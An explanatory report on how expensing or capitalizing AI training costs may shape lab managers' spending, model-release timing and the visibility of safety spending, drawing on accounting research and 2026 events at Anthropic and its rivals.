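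Investors arranged much of the financing before Anthropic's revenue surged in 2026, so they were relying on future growth. They also bought $4.5 billion of notes without Broadcom's guarantee. These B notes pay 2.75 percentage points more than the A2 notes, which have the guarantee. Epoch AI treats this gap as an upper limit on the guarantee's value, because A2 investors are also repaid first. On the $24 billion of A2 notes, the gap comes to $660 million a year.

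For the industry as a whole, The Information takes the opposite view, calling capital the primary bottleneck. It cites an estimate by Nvidia's chief executive that a gigawatt of capacity can cost $50 billion, and puts the total investment needed by 2030 at close to $7 trillion. The article introduces a panel of executives from Nebius, CoreWeave and Lambda, which are "neoclouds", companies that rent out computing and depend heavily on outside finance. Both views could be right, since a neocloud without a large supplier behind it may struggle to borrow on the terms available to Anthropic's partners.

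Epoch AI's evidence is good for the deals it covers but doesn't show how far such deals can grow. Broadcom's guarantee supports 87% of the AI XPV debt. Broadcom and its partners want to finance more than 20 gigawatts of chips for several labs by 2028. The first deal needed up to $29 billion of guarantees for slightly more than one gigawatt, so 20 gigawatts on the same terms could require nearly $580 billion, less whatever the labs had repaid by then. Broadcom expects $230 billion of revenue from AI chips in its 2028 financial year. Investors may stop trusting its guarantees long before they reach $580 billion.

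Reported profit seems to have mattered little to these lenders. Anthropic had an operating loss in 2025 and another in the first quarter of 2026, while the financing was being arranged. The lenders relied on Anthropic's five-year promise to pay, the chips they could sell if it defaulted, and the finances of Broadcom and Google. Expensing training costs increased Anthropic's reported losses, but its partners still borrowed tens of billions of dollars on the basis of its contracts.

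## Evidence that accounting choices change managers' decisions

Lenders financed chips for Anthropic while it was reporting operating losses. According to standard financial theory, managers should look past reported profit too. To maximize the company's value, they should compare the cash a project will cost from now on with the cash it will bring in, regardless of how the accounts spread the cost.

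Suppose a lab can spend $20 million this year on a new project that will bring in $24 million next year. It also spent $60 million in earlier years on a project that is now failing. Finishing that project would cost another $20 million this year and bring in only $10 million next year. The table shows the manager's choices in millions of dollars.

| Decision | Net cash from now on | This year's profit, expensed | This year's profit, capitalized |
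|---|---|---|---|
| Start the new project | +4 | −20 | 0 |
| Finish the failing project | −10 | −20 | 0 |
| Abandon the failing project | 0 | 0 | −60 |

Based on cash alone, the manager should start the new project and abandon the failing one, whichever method the lab uses. A manager who cares about this year's profit may choose differently. If the lab expenses its research, the new project reduces this year's profit by $20 million, so the manager may turn it down. If the lab capitalizes its research, the new project doesn't reduce this year's profit, but abandoning the failing one requires a $60 million write-off. The manager can postpone that loss by a year by finishing the project, provided the auditor accepts that it is still on track, but the loss will then be $10 million larger.

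### Why managers care about reported profit

Reported profit can affect a company's cash or its managers' prospects. A manager's bonus may depend on it, and a loan agreement may let the lender demand early repayment if profit falls too low. If investors value shares by reported earnings, a weak quarter reduces the amount the company can raise by selling shares and the value of its employees' shares. A board may also take a missed forecast as a sign of bad management.

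Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal (2005), in *The economic implications of corporate financial reporting*, surveyed financial executives at 401 companies and separately interviewed 20 executives. Among executives at public companies, 159 said earnings were the figure that mattered most to outsiders, and 36 said cash flow from operations. The next table shows the percentage who agreed with each statement. The public group includes the technology companies (software and biotech) and the loss-making companies.

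| Statement | Public | Private | Technology | Loss-making |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Meeting earnings targets helps us* | | | | |
| maintain or raise our share price | 82 | 39 | 83 | 85 |
| protect our managers' reputation | 77 | 72 | 88 | 81 |
| pay employees' bonuses | 40 | 63 | 42 | 36 |
| avoid breaking loan conditions | 27 | 70 | 23 | 37 |
| *To meet a target, we might* | | | | |
| cut discretionary spending | 80 | 86 | 90 | 83 |
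| delay a project at a small loss of value | 55 | 59 | 72 | 71 |
| alter accounting assumptions | 8 | 14 | 13 | 13 |

At public companies, share prices and reputation matter far more than bonuses or loan conditions. One executive told researchers, "I miss the target, I'm out of a job." At private companies, loan conditions matter much more than the share price.

The question that 80% answered by saying they would cut discretionary spending covered advertising and maintenance as well as research. A more precise question described a project that would return 16% at a company whose capital costs 12%, but would reduce the quarter's earnings by 10 cents a share. On average, executives put the chance of going ahead at 80% if the company would still meet analysts' forecast, and at 59% if the project would make it miss. The project's return was the same in both cases, so the 21-point drop measures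 the effect of missing the forecast. At technology companies the chance fell from 74% to 51%.

Few executives said they would change an accounting assumption to reach a target. One interviewed executive explained that auditors can challenge accounting policies, but not easily ordinary business decisions. These answers are mild evidence against the suspicion that cloud companies lengthen useful lives mainly to meet profit targets. But executives may have been reluctant to admit to accounting maneuvers in 2003, soon after the Enron and WorldCom scandals.

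The survey recorded what executives said they would do, and only about a tenth of those invited replied. It also didn't compare companies that expense research with companies that capitalize it, so it can't show whether a different accounting method would have prevented the cuts.

### Compulsory expensing in the United States

When FASB required companies to expense research in 1974, managers of companies that had capitalized it warned that they would spend less on it. Two studies published in 1980 tested whether they did and reached different conclusions.

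Horwitz and Kolodny (1980), in *The Economic Effects of Involuntary Uniformity in the Financial Reporting of R&D Expenditures*, compared 43 companies that had to switch to expensing R&D with similar companies that already did so. Research spending relative to sales fell by about 1.5% at the companies that had to switch and rose by about 1% at the others. Dukes, Dyckman and Elliott (1980), in *Accounting for Research and Development Costs*, found no significant effect among about two dozen companies that had to switch.

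Oswald, Simpson and Zarowin (2021), in *Capitalization vs Expensing and the Behavior of R&D Expenditures*, review both studies and consider the early research inconclusive. Companies had no uniform definition of research spending before the rule, and a recession and an energy crisis hit at about the same time. In 1984 Dukes, Dyckman, Elliott and Richardson tried to reconcile the two results. They found that research spending fell at companies that had capitalized, but these companies had also been less profitable beforehand, and some had begun to cut before the rule. In 1992 Wasley and Linsmeier found that share prices reacted to the announcement as if investors expected the later cuts, but only at companies not listed on an exchange, so any effect was probably limited to some kinds of company.

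The US rule is also less absolute than its reputation. Canace, Jackson and colleagues surveyed 184 financial officers for *Accounting for R&D*, and over 90% said their company capitalizes at least some research and development costs.

### Compulsory capitalizing in Britain

Starting in 2005, British companies went through the opposite change. UK rules had let them choose whether to expense or capitalize development costs, but IFRS required them to capitalize any that met its conditions. Oswald and colleagues compared 82 companies that had to switch from expensing with 18 that had always capitalized, over four years under each set of rules.

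In the year of the change, the growth rate of research spending rose by about 28 percentage points more at the companies that switched. By that estimate, a company that would otherwise have raised its research budget from £10 million to £11 million raised it to £13.8 million. The extra spending equaled about 3% of sales. Growth didn't accelerate further in later years, and the researchers found no sign that companies had relabeled administrative costs as research.

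The direction of this result is more convincing than its size. The comparison group has only 18 companies, and the effect isn't always statistically significant on all three of the study's measures unless the researchers limit the influence of extreme values. The companies that switched had also previously chosen to expense, so they may have differed in other ways. But two other comparisons support the finding. Companies that switched in 2005 or 2006 increased research faster than those that switched later, and companies that switched increased it faster than those that kept expensing.

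Pressure to report higher profits probably explains part of the increase. Among the switching companies on the main London market, 80% used a profit measure to set annual bonuses, and none reported adjusting it for the new treatment of research. But the gap between the buying and selling prices of these companies' shares narrowed, which suggests investors had become better informed. Ryu and Zarowin (2024), in *Can the Stock Market Capitalize R&D Expenditures?*, found that without capitalization, UK investors couldn't distinguish more valuable research from less valuable research. A company might therefore gain some of the same benefit by disclosing more about its research while still expensing it.

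In a larger study, *R&D Accounting, Earnings Management, and Investment Efficiency*, Oswald, Ryu and Zarowin (2023) followed 134 British companies that switched to capitalizing research costs and 141 that continued to expense them. They found that both groups had been cutting research to avoid losses or meet analysts' forecasts. The companies that still expensed kept making these cuts, while those that switched stopped and instead capitalized a larger share of their research costs when they needed to reach a target. Capitalizing protected their research budgets but made their reported profit less reliable, because managers used their discretion over what to capitalize to reach targets, as critics of capitalizing fear.

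The nearest evidence from the software industry is weaker. Dinh, Sidhu and Yu found in 2019 that US software companies, which must capitalize some development costs, are less likely to underinvest in research than other high-tech companies. Oswald, Ryu and Zarowin object that software companies differ from other high-tech companies in ways that could explain the result.

### Keeping a failing project alive

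*R&D Capitalization and Reputation-Driven Real Earnings Management* (Seybert, 2010) reports an experiment with MBA students. Participants responsible for starting a research project overinvested in it more when the company capitalized research costs than when it expensed them. Abandoning a capitalized project forces a write-off, which can damage the reputation of the manager who proposed it.

The 2010 article also included a survey of executives, which Seybert later retracted because of concerns about the source of the data. The retraction didn't cover the experiment. Seybert surveyed 79 executives for a replacement, *Experienced Executives' Views of the Effects of R&D Capitalization* (2016). They thought a manager would be more likely to continue a failing project if the company had capitalized it, and that abandoning it in that case would do more harm to the manager's reputation and the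 share price. They also said they would recommend continuing such a project to avoid missing analysts' forecasts.

This evidence is weaker than the evidence on expensing, because the students and executives were not deciding about real projects. The logic is still strong, and the temptation to continue a failing project grows with the amount on the balance sheet. A lab that had capitalized a $10 billion model would have far more reason to keep trying to rescue it than a lab that had already expensed the cost.

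### Depreciation and replacing old equipment

Depreciation can create a similar reluctance to replace old equipment. Suppose a company wants to replace the $60,000 server after two years and can sell it for $25,000. The sale brings in the same cash under any depreciation method, but the method changes the loss the company reports. With equal yearly charges over six years, the server's book value is $40,000 and the loss is $15,000. With the sum-of-the-years'-digits method, which charges more in the early years, the book value is about $28,600 and the loss is about $3,600.

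*The effect of firms' depreciation method choice on managers' capital investment decisions* (Jackson 2008) describes experiments in which managers below executive level decided whether to keep an asset or replace it. Replacing it always produced more cash, so any manager who kept the old asset because of its book value gave up money.

Company data are consistent with this explanation. Jackson, Liu and Cecchini (2009), in *Economic consequences of firms' depreciation method choice*, found that companies using accelerated depreciation made significantly larger capital investments than companies using equal yearly charges. Many companies had switched to equal charges over the previous two decades, and those companies made smaller investments. The link may not be entirely causal, because a company has good reason to choose accelerated depreciation if it expects to replace its equipment often.

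### How far the findings apply to AI labs

None of these studies examined a company like a frontier lab. Graham and colleagues counted a company as fast-growing if its sales had risen more than 5% a year, while Anthropic's revenue grew nearly fifteenfold in the year to mid-2026.

The survey finding most likely to apply to AI labs is that managers cut or delay spending to meet a target. Technology companies were more willing than others to do both. Investors' tolerance of losses offers only limited protection against this. Loss-making companies gave earnings less weight than profitable ones did, yet 71% of them would delay a project to meet a target, compared with 51% of profitable companies. Investors who accept a loss may still react badly if it is larger than they expected.

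The pressure is weaker when no target is within reach. OpenAI's losses exceed its revenue, so postponing a project could not produce a profit. Anthropic is much closer to a profit. It could have avoided its operating loss in the third quarter of 2026 by buying about a ninth less short-term computing, if its revenue had held up. It reported the loss anyway, even though this was the last full quarter before it filed its prospectus. That is one piece of evidence against a strong effect, but Anthropic may have needed the computing to serve customers, and investors who relied on its adjusted operating profit saw no loss.

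A lab with a long-term take-or-pay computing contract bears the same cost whether or not it trains a model, so canceling a training run doesn't raise that quarter's profit unless the lab can sell the capacity or use it for paying customers. A manager trying to meet a profit target would raise profit more by cutting costs the lab can still avoid, such as short-term computing, new hires, purchased data and outside contractors. Small research programs that depend on such spending are therefore more vulnerable to cuts than the largest training runs.

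Founders who hold most of the votes are hard to dismiss over a bad quarter, so founder control should reduce the effect of accounting on decisions. Bazaz, in *The economic effects of FASB Statement No. 2*, expected owner-controlled companies to cut research less than manager-controlled ones after the 1974 rule. In a 1991 study, Dechow and Sloan found that research spending grew more slowly in a chief executive's last years, but that the slowdown was smaller if the executive owned more shares. In the executive survey, however, 58% of executives at companies where insiders held large stakes said they would delay a project to meet a target, compared with 52% where insiders held small stakes, and the difference wasn't statistically significant.

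Founders also have their own reasons to care about the share price. Anthropic pays its staff largely in shares, so a fall in the price would make it harder to keep researchers. Going public adds to the pressure, because analysts then publish forecasts that the company can miss. Darrough and Rangan found in 2005 that research spending tended to grow less at companies whose managers sold more of their own shares in the initial public offering.

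Loan conditions probably matter less to Anthropic than to the private companies in the survey, because it has ample cash and its partners do much of the borrowing. A neocloud with heavy debt and little cash has more reason to worry about the profit figures in its loan agreements.

The 28-point increase in Britain is the result least likely to apply to AI labs. A similar rule change would have little effect on a frontier lab, because the lab could capitalize little of its research spending. The supply of chips, power and cash also limits a lab's research more directly than reported profit does. A profitable company that fine-tunes existing models with an established method is more like the British companies, and could capitalize a larger share of its work.

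The risk that managers will continue failed projects to avoid a write-off is small at labs that expense their training costs, since these labs have no capitalized cost to write off. The risk would become serious if labs began to capitalize large runs, and more so at well-funded labs, which can afford to continue weak projects. Founder control might not help, since the founder who would have to cancel a project could be the one who championed it.

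The depreciation findings apply mainly to the companies that own the chips. The hyperscalers are profitable public companies with many analysts following them, so they resemble the companies in these studies much more than the labs do. A three-year-old server has more book value left under a six-year useful life than under a four-year one, which makes replacing it early look more expensive. But Amazon's early retirement of equipment in 2024 shows that a high book value doesn't always stop a company from replacing its machines.

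## Whether the accounting adds pressure to release models quickly

The studies of managers found that reported profit can affect how much a company spends on research. But by the time a lab decides whether to release a finished model, it has already spent most of the money for developing it. Waiting may reduce sales, leave computing capacity idle or give a rival time to catch up, whichever accounting method the lab uses. Accounting adds to this pressure only if it makes waiting look worse than it is for the business.

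### A finished model held back for three months

Suppose a lab spends $10 billion on a model and finishes it on December 31. After the cost of serving customers, it expects the model to earn $1.5 billion a month for a year, or $18 billion in total. The lab considers delaying the model's release by three months for safety work.

The table shows the lab's profit from the model in the first quarter of the new year, in billions of dollars. For simplicity, the last column assumes the lab capitalizes the whole $10 billion, which US rules would not allow, and amortizes it over 12 months.

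| Decision | Earned from the model | Profit, expensed | Profit, capitalized |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release on January 1 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 2.0 |
| Delay until April 1 | 0 | 0 | −2.5 |
| Abandon the model | 0 | 0 | −10.0 |

The delay lowers the quarter's profit by $4.5 billion under either method. If the lab expensed the training cost, it deducted the full $10 billion the year before and reports zero profit for the quarter. If it capitalized the cost, it reports a $2.5 billion loss, because US rules start amortization when software is ready for use, even if no customer has it yet. The lab would have recorded the same $2.5 billion of amortization if it had released the model on time, so amortization doesn't make waiting more expensive.

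The methods differ more if the lab abandons the model. Abandoning it instead of releasing it in January lowers the quarter's profit by $4.5 billion under expensing and by $12 billion under capitalizing. The full-year difference is $18 billion under both methods, but capitalizing puts much more of it in the quarter of the decision because of the write-off.

Because labs now expense training costs, they can shelve a model that cost $10 billion to train without reporting any new loss on it. This makes it easier, as far as the accounts go, to withhold a model. If labs capitalized training costs, an executive who wanted to delay a release would have to defend a quarterly loss, and one who wanted to cancel it would have to defend a $10 billion write-off.

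If labs capitalized training costs, the reason for delaying a release would also affect when amortization starts. If the model must still pass safety tests before release, the lab hasn't completed substantial testing, so amortization doesn't start. If the model has passed its tests and the lab is waiting for other companies to fix security flaws that the model could exploit, amortization starts immediately.

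A long delay could also force a write-down. Suppose the lab expects a rival to make its model obsolete by the end of December, no matter when the lab releases it. With a three-month delay, the model would still earn $13.5 billion, more than its $10 billion book value. With a six-month delay, it would earn only $9 billion, and the lab would have to write it down to fair value.

Capitalizing training costs could also delay a release. If $2 billion of an old model's cost were still on the balance sheet, the lab would have to expense it in the quarter it finished the replacement, which would give managers a reason to keep testing the new model a little longer.

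### Rivals and the length of a model's earning period

The cost of the three-month delay depends mostly on competitors. If the model still sells for 12 months after its April release, the lab receives the same $18 billion three months later, which costs it about $0.3 billion at an interest rate of 8% a year. If a rival ends the model's sales in December regardless of the release date, the lab loses $4.5 billion. Neither figure depends on the accounting method. Both may be too high for a lab with an older model on sale, since some customers would keep paying for that model during the delay.

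PitchBook estimates that a lead on benchmarks has a half-life of six to 12 months, but that the cost of switching suppliers protects a lab for longer. A three-month delay would take up a quarter to half of that half-life. In the marketplace data from Zhang and colleagues, the median model lost half its share within 12 weeks, which suggests an even shorter period for customers who can switch easily.

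Anthropic faced this pressure in September 2026. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3. Within weeks, Astra accounted for about 13% of business spending on AI tracked by Ramp, a corporate expense platform, compared with about 8% for Anthropic's Claude Fable. On September 12, Amodei published an essay calling on the whole industry to slow down. A week later, three people told Reuters that Anthropic was considering releasing a new model to counter OpenAI's momentum before its own stock market listing (The Straits Times, *Anthropic considers releasing new AI model ahead of IPO, sources say*, 2026). One of them said Anthropic was still evaluating the model's safety.

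Some investors told Reuters they were reconsidering Anthropic's position as the leading supplier to businesses. Others saw no serious threat, because large companies are slow to change suppliers. Neither group's reasoning involved how Anthropic accounts for training.

### Capacity a lab must pay for anyway

Anthropic orders its computing 12 to 18 months in advance, which leaves it little room to cut costs at short notice. Strauss and O'Reilly compare it to an airline that has leased its planes, whose profit then depends on filling the seats at high enough prices. Unused computing time can't be sold later, just as an empty seat can't be sold after takeoff.

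A lab's bet is harder in one respect, because it may have to order computing capacity before it has trained the model that will use it. Mills (2026) reports in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* that Anthropic's customers can reduce their usage fairly quickly, while some of Anthropic's own contracts require it to make minimum payments regardless of demand. Missing certain obligations could trigger defaults under other agreements and put its access to computing at risk.

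If the lab in the example had reserved capacity for the new model at $0.5 billion a month and had no other use for it, the delay would cost another $1.5 billion. This pressure comes from the cash cost, so it would exist even if the lab never published accounts.

The airline comparison exaggerates the waste, though, because a lab can use spare capacity for research or older models. Anthropic also had too little computing capacity in 2026. It had underestimated its needs and spent $5.0 billion on short-term capacity in the third quarter. During such a shortage, postponing a model could save money if it let the lab rent less short-term capacity. The pressure to fill capacity would become much stronger if demand grew more slowly than Anthropic's commitments for later years.

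A lab that buys its chips pays for them up front but records the expense over several years as depreciation. SpaceX has already paid for its chips, so holding back an xAI model doesn't increase what it pays for them, but depreciation still reduces its reported profit every quarter. Managers who watch that figure could feel pressure to release a model because of money they spent years ago, although the revenue the chips could earn is a better reason to use them.

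### Quarterly results after a listing

Anthropic listed its shares on November 19, 2026, and managers of a listed company have a reason to care whether a release comes before or after a quarter ends. If the example lab's release slipped by two weeks, from mid-December to the start of January, about $0.7 billion of earnings would move into the next quarter. Anthropic's operating loss in the third quarter of 2026 was smaller than that, so a delay could decide whether a lab reports a profit even if it hardly matters to the business.

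This is an effect of accounting in the broad sense, since it comes from dividing time into reporting periods. But the $0.7 billion is the same whether the lab expenses or capitalizes its training costs.

Investors also seem to have paid most attention to Anthropic's revenue. In October, Mowshowitz judged from prediction markets that news of slower third-quarter growth had lowered Anthropic's expected value by only about 4%, because people already knew it had been through a difficult period. He attributed the difficulties partly to its Opus models, several of which users had disliked, and to the strength of Astra. Revenue growth gives a lab a strong reason to release a better model soon, and revenue doesn't depend on how the lab accounts for its training costs. The operating loss that Anthropic reported on November 2 didn't deter buyers. Its shares opened 34% above the offer price, according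 to a headline on the page of EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026).

OpenAI is a rough comparison because it is still private. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, confirmed in September that it would not go public in 2026, saying concerns about AI safety made it a bad time to list. OpenAI had released Astra nine days earlier. A lab evidently doesn't need public shareholders to release models quickly, though a listing could still add to the pressure.

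Some investors want more caution. Law360's *NYC Comptroller Urges Anthropic To Ease Risks Before IPO* reports that New York City's comptroller, Mark Levine, urged Anthropic to pause its listing until it had resolved concerns about governance, safety and the pace of development. In Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky*, by contrast, an analyst advised investors to watch whether stronger safeguards could slow releases or limit what Anthropic earns from its most capable models.

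### Whether visible losses make a lab hurry

Expensing may also push a lab to release a model earlier. The lab in the example charged $10 billion against profit in the year before the model could earn anything. Its managers may want to release the model quickly to justify the spending, and investors who have just seen a large loss may be impatient for revenue. If the lab had capitalized the cost, it would have reported no loss on the model that year and would have had less reason to hurry.

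This argument is most convincing for a lab that must keep raising money from people who judge it by its reported losses. OpenAI's losses exceed its revenue, so it fits that description better than Anthropic does. But OpenAI probably has to pay most of the costs behind those losses in cash, and a lab that is using up its cash needs revenue soon under any accounting method.

Investors bought Anthropic's shares despite the huge net losses caused by its convertible notes, which suggests that they can disregard a loss they understand. By Mowshowitz's count, the company has raised $141 billion and still has most of it, so it can afford to wait for a model to earn money.

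Pressure for profit doesn't always speed up a release, either. The Straits Times reports that Anthropic discussed in September how to balance investment in new models against higher profitability, because rising interest rates had made investors care more about when profits would arrive. In those discussions, profit was partly a reason to spend less on releases. Higher interest rates do make postponing a release more expensive, but this effect is small next to that of competition. Raising the rate in the example from 8% to 12% increases the cost of a three-month postponement from about $0.3 billion to $0.5 billion.

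Expensing probably makes a well-funded lab slightly more willing to delay releasing a finished model, because the model has no book value left to write down. For a lab that is short of money, the reported loss may matter more, but its effect is hard to separate from that of the shortage.

### What Anthropic tells investors about safety and revenue

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh shareholders' financial interests against the company's stated public purpose and the interests of other people it affects. That purpose is the responsible development of advanced AI "for the long-term benefit of humanity". The directors could therefore delay a model at shareholders' expense without breaching their duty. The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects most of the directors, and its trustees are meant to have no financial stake in the company, as Anthropic explains on the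 cover of its prospectus. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that being a public benefit corporation might lead some investors to value Anthropic's shares less highly.

Anthropic warns in the prospectus that safety measures may slow its progress compared with competitors and affect its revenue growth, and that its directors' duties may conflict with its financial performance. However, Mills reports that Anthropic also says its success depends largely on having the best frontier models, whose capabilities may "advance more rapidly than our ability to develop, validate, and implement" safety measures.

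These warnings are limited evidence of what Anthropic will do. Companies include risk factors partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so they list many things that may never happen. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic plays down both the danger and its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety in the filing so that it sounds like a normal company. On the day of the listing, Amodei promised that neither commercial nor political pressure would determine how fast Anthropic develops AI, according to EconoTimes.

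Anthropic may soon have to act on that promise. In the November amendment, it told investors that it "may imminently meet" its definition of research dramatically accelerated by AI. Rijo explains that meeting this definition could trigger extra safety rules under its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's published framework for managing its models' risks.

Anthropic had already loosened that framework because of competition. In February 2026, it dropped its pledge to stop training if a model reached a certain threshold and it couldn't be certain the model would be safe. One executive told TIME it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead", as quoted in Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, has an appendix called "Commitments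 Related to Competitors". In June, two Anthropic authors wrote that the company would pause only if its frontier rivals verifiably did the same, according to Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*.

All of these stated reasons concern rivals rather than reported profit. This is only weak evidence that accounting played no part, because a company would be unlikely to admit that it had hurried a model to improve its quarterly results. But competition alone explains the change in policy well enough.

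### Models delayed, restricted or withdrawn

Anthropic disclosed in its prospectus that it had postponed pre-training, the long first stage of training, for a new frontier model by more than a month. It used the time to improve its protection against theft of the model's weights, the numbers that store what a model has learned. It didn't name the model, date the delay or say whether the launch moved, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic files for IPO and discloses delay in AI training* (2026). It acknowledged that such interruptions may delay revenue and harm its competitive position.

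The disclosure is good evidence that Anthropic will sometimes accept a delay, but weaker evidence that it would hold back a finished model. Anthropic hadn't yet paid for the main training run, so waiting postponed some of the expense as well as the revenue. Better security also protects Anthropic's trade secrets, so it had a commercial reason for the delay as well as a safety one.

Claude Mythos Preview is a closer match to the example. In spring 2026, Anthropic considered the model too dangerous for general release and gave access only to selected organizations, through a program called Glasswing. Because Anthropic expenses its training costs, keeping the model from most customers required no write-off. This fits the idea that expensing makes restraint easier, but Anthropic might have made the same choice if it had capitalized those costs. Even then, it might not have had to write the model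 down, because the model was still in use.

Anthropic may have restricted the model to prevent misuse, and it may also have lacked the computing capacity to serve a large model to everyone. The blog Rentier Digital argues that showing a powerful model while holding it back appeals to investors, because it suggests the company has something its rivals lack. The restriction did not fully work. According to Tech Trenches, an unauthorized group used a contractor's access to reach the model on the day it was announced.

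A government can also force a developer to withdraw a model. On June 12, 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend its two most powerful models. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* points out that outsiders could hardly tell this from a voluntary pause. Another commentary, *Concerning macrostrategic implications of Fable 5 export*, warned that the export ban on Fable 5 could hurt Anthropic's listing if the company couldn't sell its best models abroad. Because the suspension was ordered, it isn't evidence that Anthropic was willing to wait. But if Anthropic had capitalized the two models, the order could have forced it to test them for impairment, which might have led to a large accounting loss on top of the lost sales.

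Anthropic has also given up sales over how customers may use its models. It refused to give the Pentagon permission to use them for all lawful purposes, which could have included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In February President Trump said he had directed federal agencies to stop using its technology. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports the company's warning that the dispute could lead other customers to delay or forgo purchases. The refusal shows that Anthropic will give up revenue for some principles. But it was not responding to a rival's launch in that case, so it may be less willing to give up revenue by releasing a model late.

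### Time between releases

OpenAI launched o3, GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 about four months apart in 2025. In 2026 it launched GPT-6.1 Terra less than two months after GPT-6 Astra. Those dates alone don't prove OpenAI is speeding up. Terra's prices were 50% lower, according to a Radar Digital headline, so it may be a cheaper companion to Astra rather than its successor. A lab can also release more often by splitting the same progress into smaller steps.

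Even if labs were clearly releasing models faster, that would be poor evidence that accounting was the cause. The big US labs appear to have expensed their training costs throughout, so their accounting method can't explain why they would release models faster now than in 2025. Release dates would be more informative if one of these labs started capitalizing large training runs and then changed its pace. Comparing US labs with MiniMax and Zhipu, which report under international or similar rules, would be less useful because the Chinese labs also differ in their access to chips, their funding and their prices.

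## Where safety spending appears in company accounts

Executives told Graham and colleagues that they would cut discretionary spending to reach a profit target, and much safety research is discretionary. An outsider would struggle to notice such a cut at an AI lab, because the lab's safety costs are spread across several lines of its accounts and mixed with other costs.

### Five safety costs and their likely lines

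Some companies group their expenses by purpose, such as cost of revenue and research, and others by kind, such as staff and depreciation. The figures published from Anthropic's filing separate computing, staff and other costs, which is closer to grouping by kind. The table shows where five safety costs would probably go under each method.

| Safety cost | Accounts arranged by purpose | Accounts arranged by kind |
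|---|---|---|
| Alignment research | Research | Staff, computing |
| Pre-release testing | Research, or a software asset in some cases | Staff, computing |
| Filters run on each request | Cost of revenue | Computing |
| Monitoring after release | Cost of revenue or administration | Staff, computing |
| Outside audits | Administration, or research if the findings shape the model | Other costs |

Alignment research studies how to make AI systems do what their developers intend. A lab would record it as research, together with work on making models faster or better at coding.

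A filter is often a small model that checks requests and answers for dangerous content. The cost of training it counts as research, while the cost of running it counts as part of serving customers and rises with sales. If half of Anthropic's $9.9 billion of computing in the third quarter of 2026 served customers, and filters used 5% of that half, the filters would have cost about $250 million and lowered gross margin by 1.5 percentage points. Investors would have seen only the $9.9 billion total.

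Spending on monitoring is harder to assign to one category. The people who look for misuse after release may work in operations, security or legal teams, and they may also look for stolen credit cards. If a lab gives an outside auditor free use of a model instead of paying a fee, the cost of the audit falls under computing.

A lab could add up the five costs only by tagging staff time and computing by purpose across all these teams. The research total is too broad to show changes in safety spending. A chart in R&D World puts Anthropic's research and development at $9.74 billion for the first half of 2026, or about 57% of its operating costs. A $97 million safety program would be 1% of that sum, so a lab could double or close it without visibly changing the total.

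### How capitalizing would divide the costs further

If a lab capitalized some of its development costs, it could include the cost of final safety tests on a working model in the asset, but it would still expense monitoring of the model after release.

Suppose a lab spends $24 million on final safety tests just before it releases a model on July 1, then $2 million a month on monitoring for the 12 months the model is on sale. The table shows the safety costs the lab deducts from operating profit, in millions of dollars, assuming all the tests qualify.

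| | Release year | Following year | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests expensed | 36 | 12 | 48 |
| Tests capitalized | 24 | 24 | 48 |

Capitalizing changes EBITDA more than operating profit because EBITDA excludes amortization. The $24 million of amortized testing would never reduce EBITDA, while the $24 million of monitoring would. A manager judged on EBITDA would have a reason to prefer tests before release, even if monitoring caught more problems.

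Capitalizing the testers' salaries would also obscure what the money bought. Under FASB's *Disaggregation of Income Statement Expenses* (2024), a new rule on breaking down costs, pay that a company capitalizes as software later counts as amortization, so the salaries would no longer appear as employee pay.

### Training that serves two purposes

In training from human feedback, people compare a model's answers and the lab trains the model to produce the kind they prefer. They may prefer correct answers over wrong ones, and refusals over answers that explain how to make a weapon. The same spending on computing and staff therefore makes the model both more useful and safer. Accountants call an expense that produces two or more results a joint cost.

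Suppose a $1 billion project includes $30 million of work done only for safety, $200 million of training from human feedback and $770 million of other work. Its safety spending is between $30 million and $230 million, depending on how much of the feedback training counts as safety work.

| Share of feedback training counted as safety | Safety spending, $ millions | Share of project |
|---|---|---|
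| None | 30 | 3% |
| Half | 130 | 13% |
| All | 230 | 23% |

The lab does the same work in each row. No measurement can identify the right row, because the lab paid for the two results together.

The lab could narrow the range by estimating what each result would have cost alone. Suppose training the model only to be useful would have cost $170 million, and training it only to be safe would have cost $90 million. Adding safety then cost $30 million, the difference between $200 million and $170 million. A reasonable safety share lies between $30 million and $90 million, which puts the project's total safety spending between $60 million and $120 million.

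This method is fairer than picking a percentage, but it relies on estimating the cost of two training runs that never took place, so an auditor would have little to check the estimates against. Even the $30 million of work classed as safety-only may have commercial value, since a method for making models follow instructions reliably also makes them easier to sell.

### What US accounting rules require

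Two recent FASB rules make public companies say more about their expenses. Neither asks for safety spending by name.

One of them, ASU 2023-07, concerns segments, the parts of a business whose results a company reports separately. FASB (2023) requires a company to disclose the significant segment expenses that it regularly reports to its chief operating decision maker, usually the chief executive. PwC explains that the rule also covers expenses that are easy to compute from those reports, if they are significant to the segment and included in its reported profit. Companies with a single segment must comply too, according to EY's *FASB requires public entities to disclose significant segment expenses* (2023), so a lab can't avoid the rule by treating itself as one business.

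Suppose a chief executive's monthly report shows $3 billion of computing costs and the share used for safety work, 6%. The $180 million spent on safety is easy to compute from those figures, so the lab would have to disclose it if the amount was significant. If the report gave only the $3 billion, the lab would have no safety figure to disclose. A lab that wanted to keep its safety spending private would have a reason to leave it out of the chief executive's regular reports, which could make the spending harder to manage.

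The other rule, ASU 2024-03, applies to annual periods that begin after December 15, 2026, so companies that report by calendar year must first follow it in their 2027 accounts. Companies must show how much of each main expense line consists of inventory purchases, employee pay, depreciation, amortization of intangible assets, and depletion of oil, gas and other natural resources. RSM's *FASB issues final guidance on disaggregated expense disclosures* explains that everything else in the line goes into "other items", which the company only has to describe in words.

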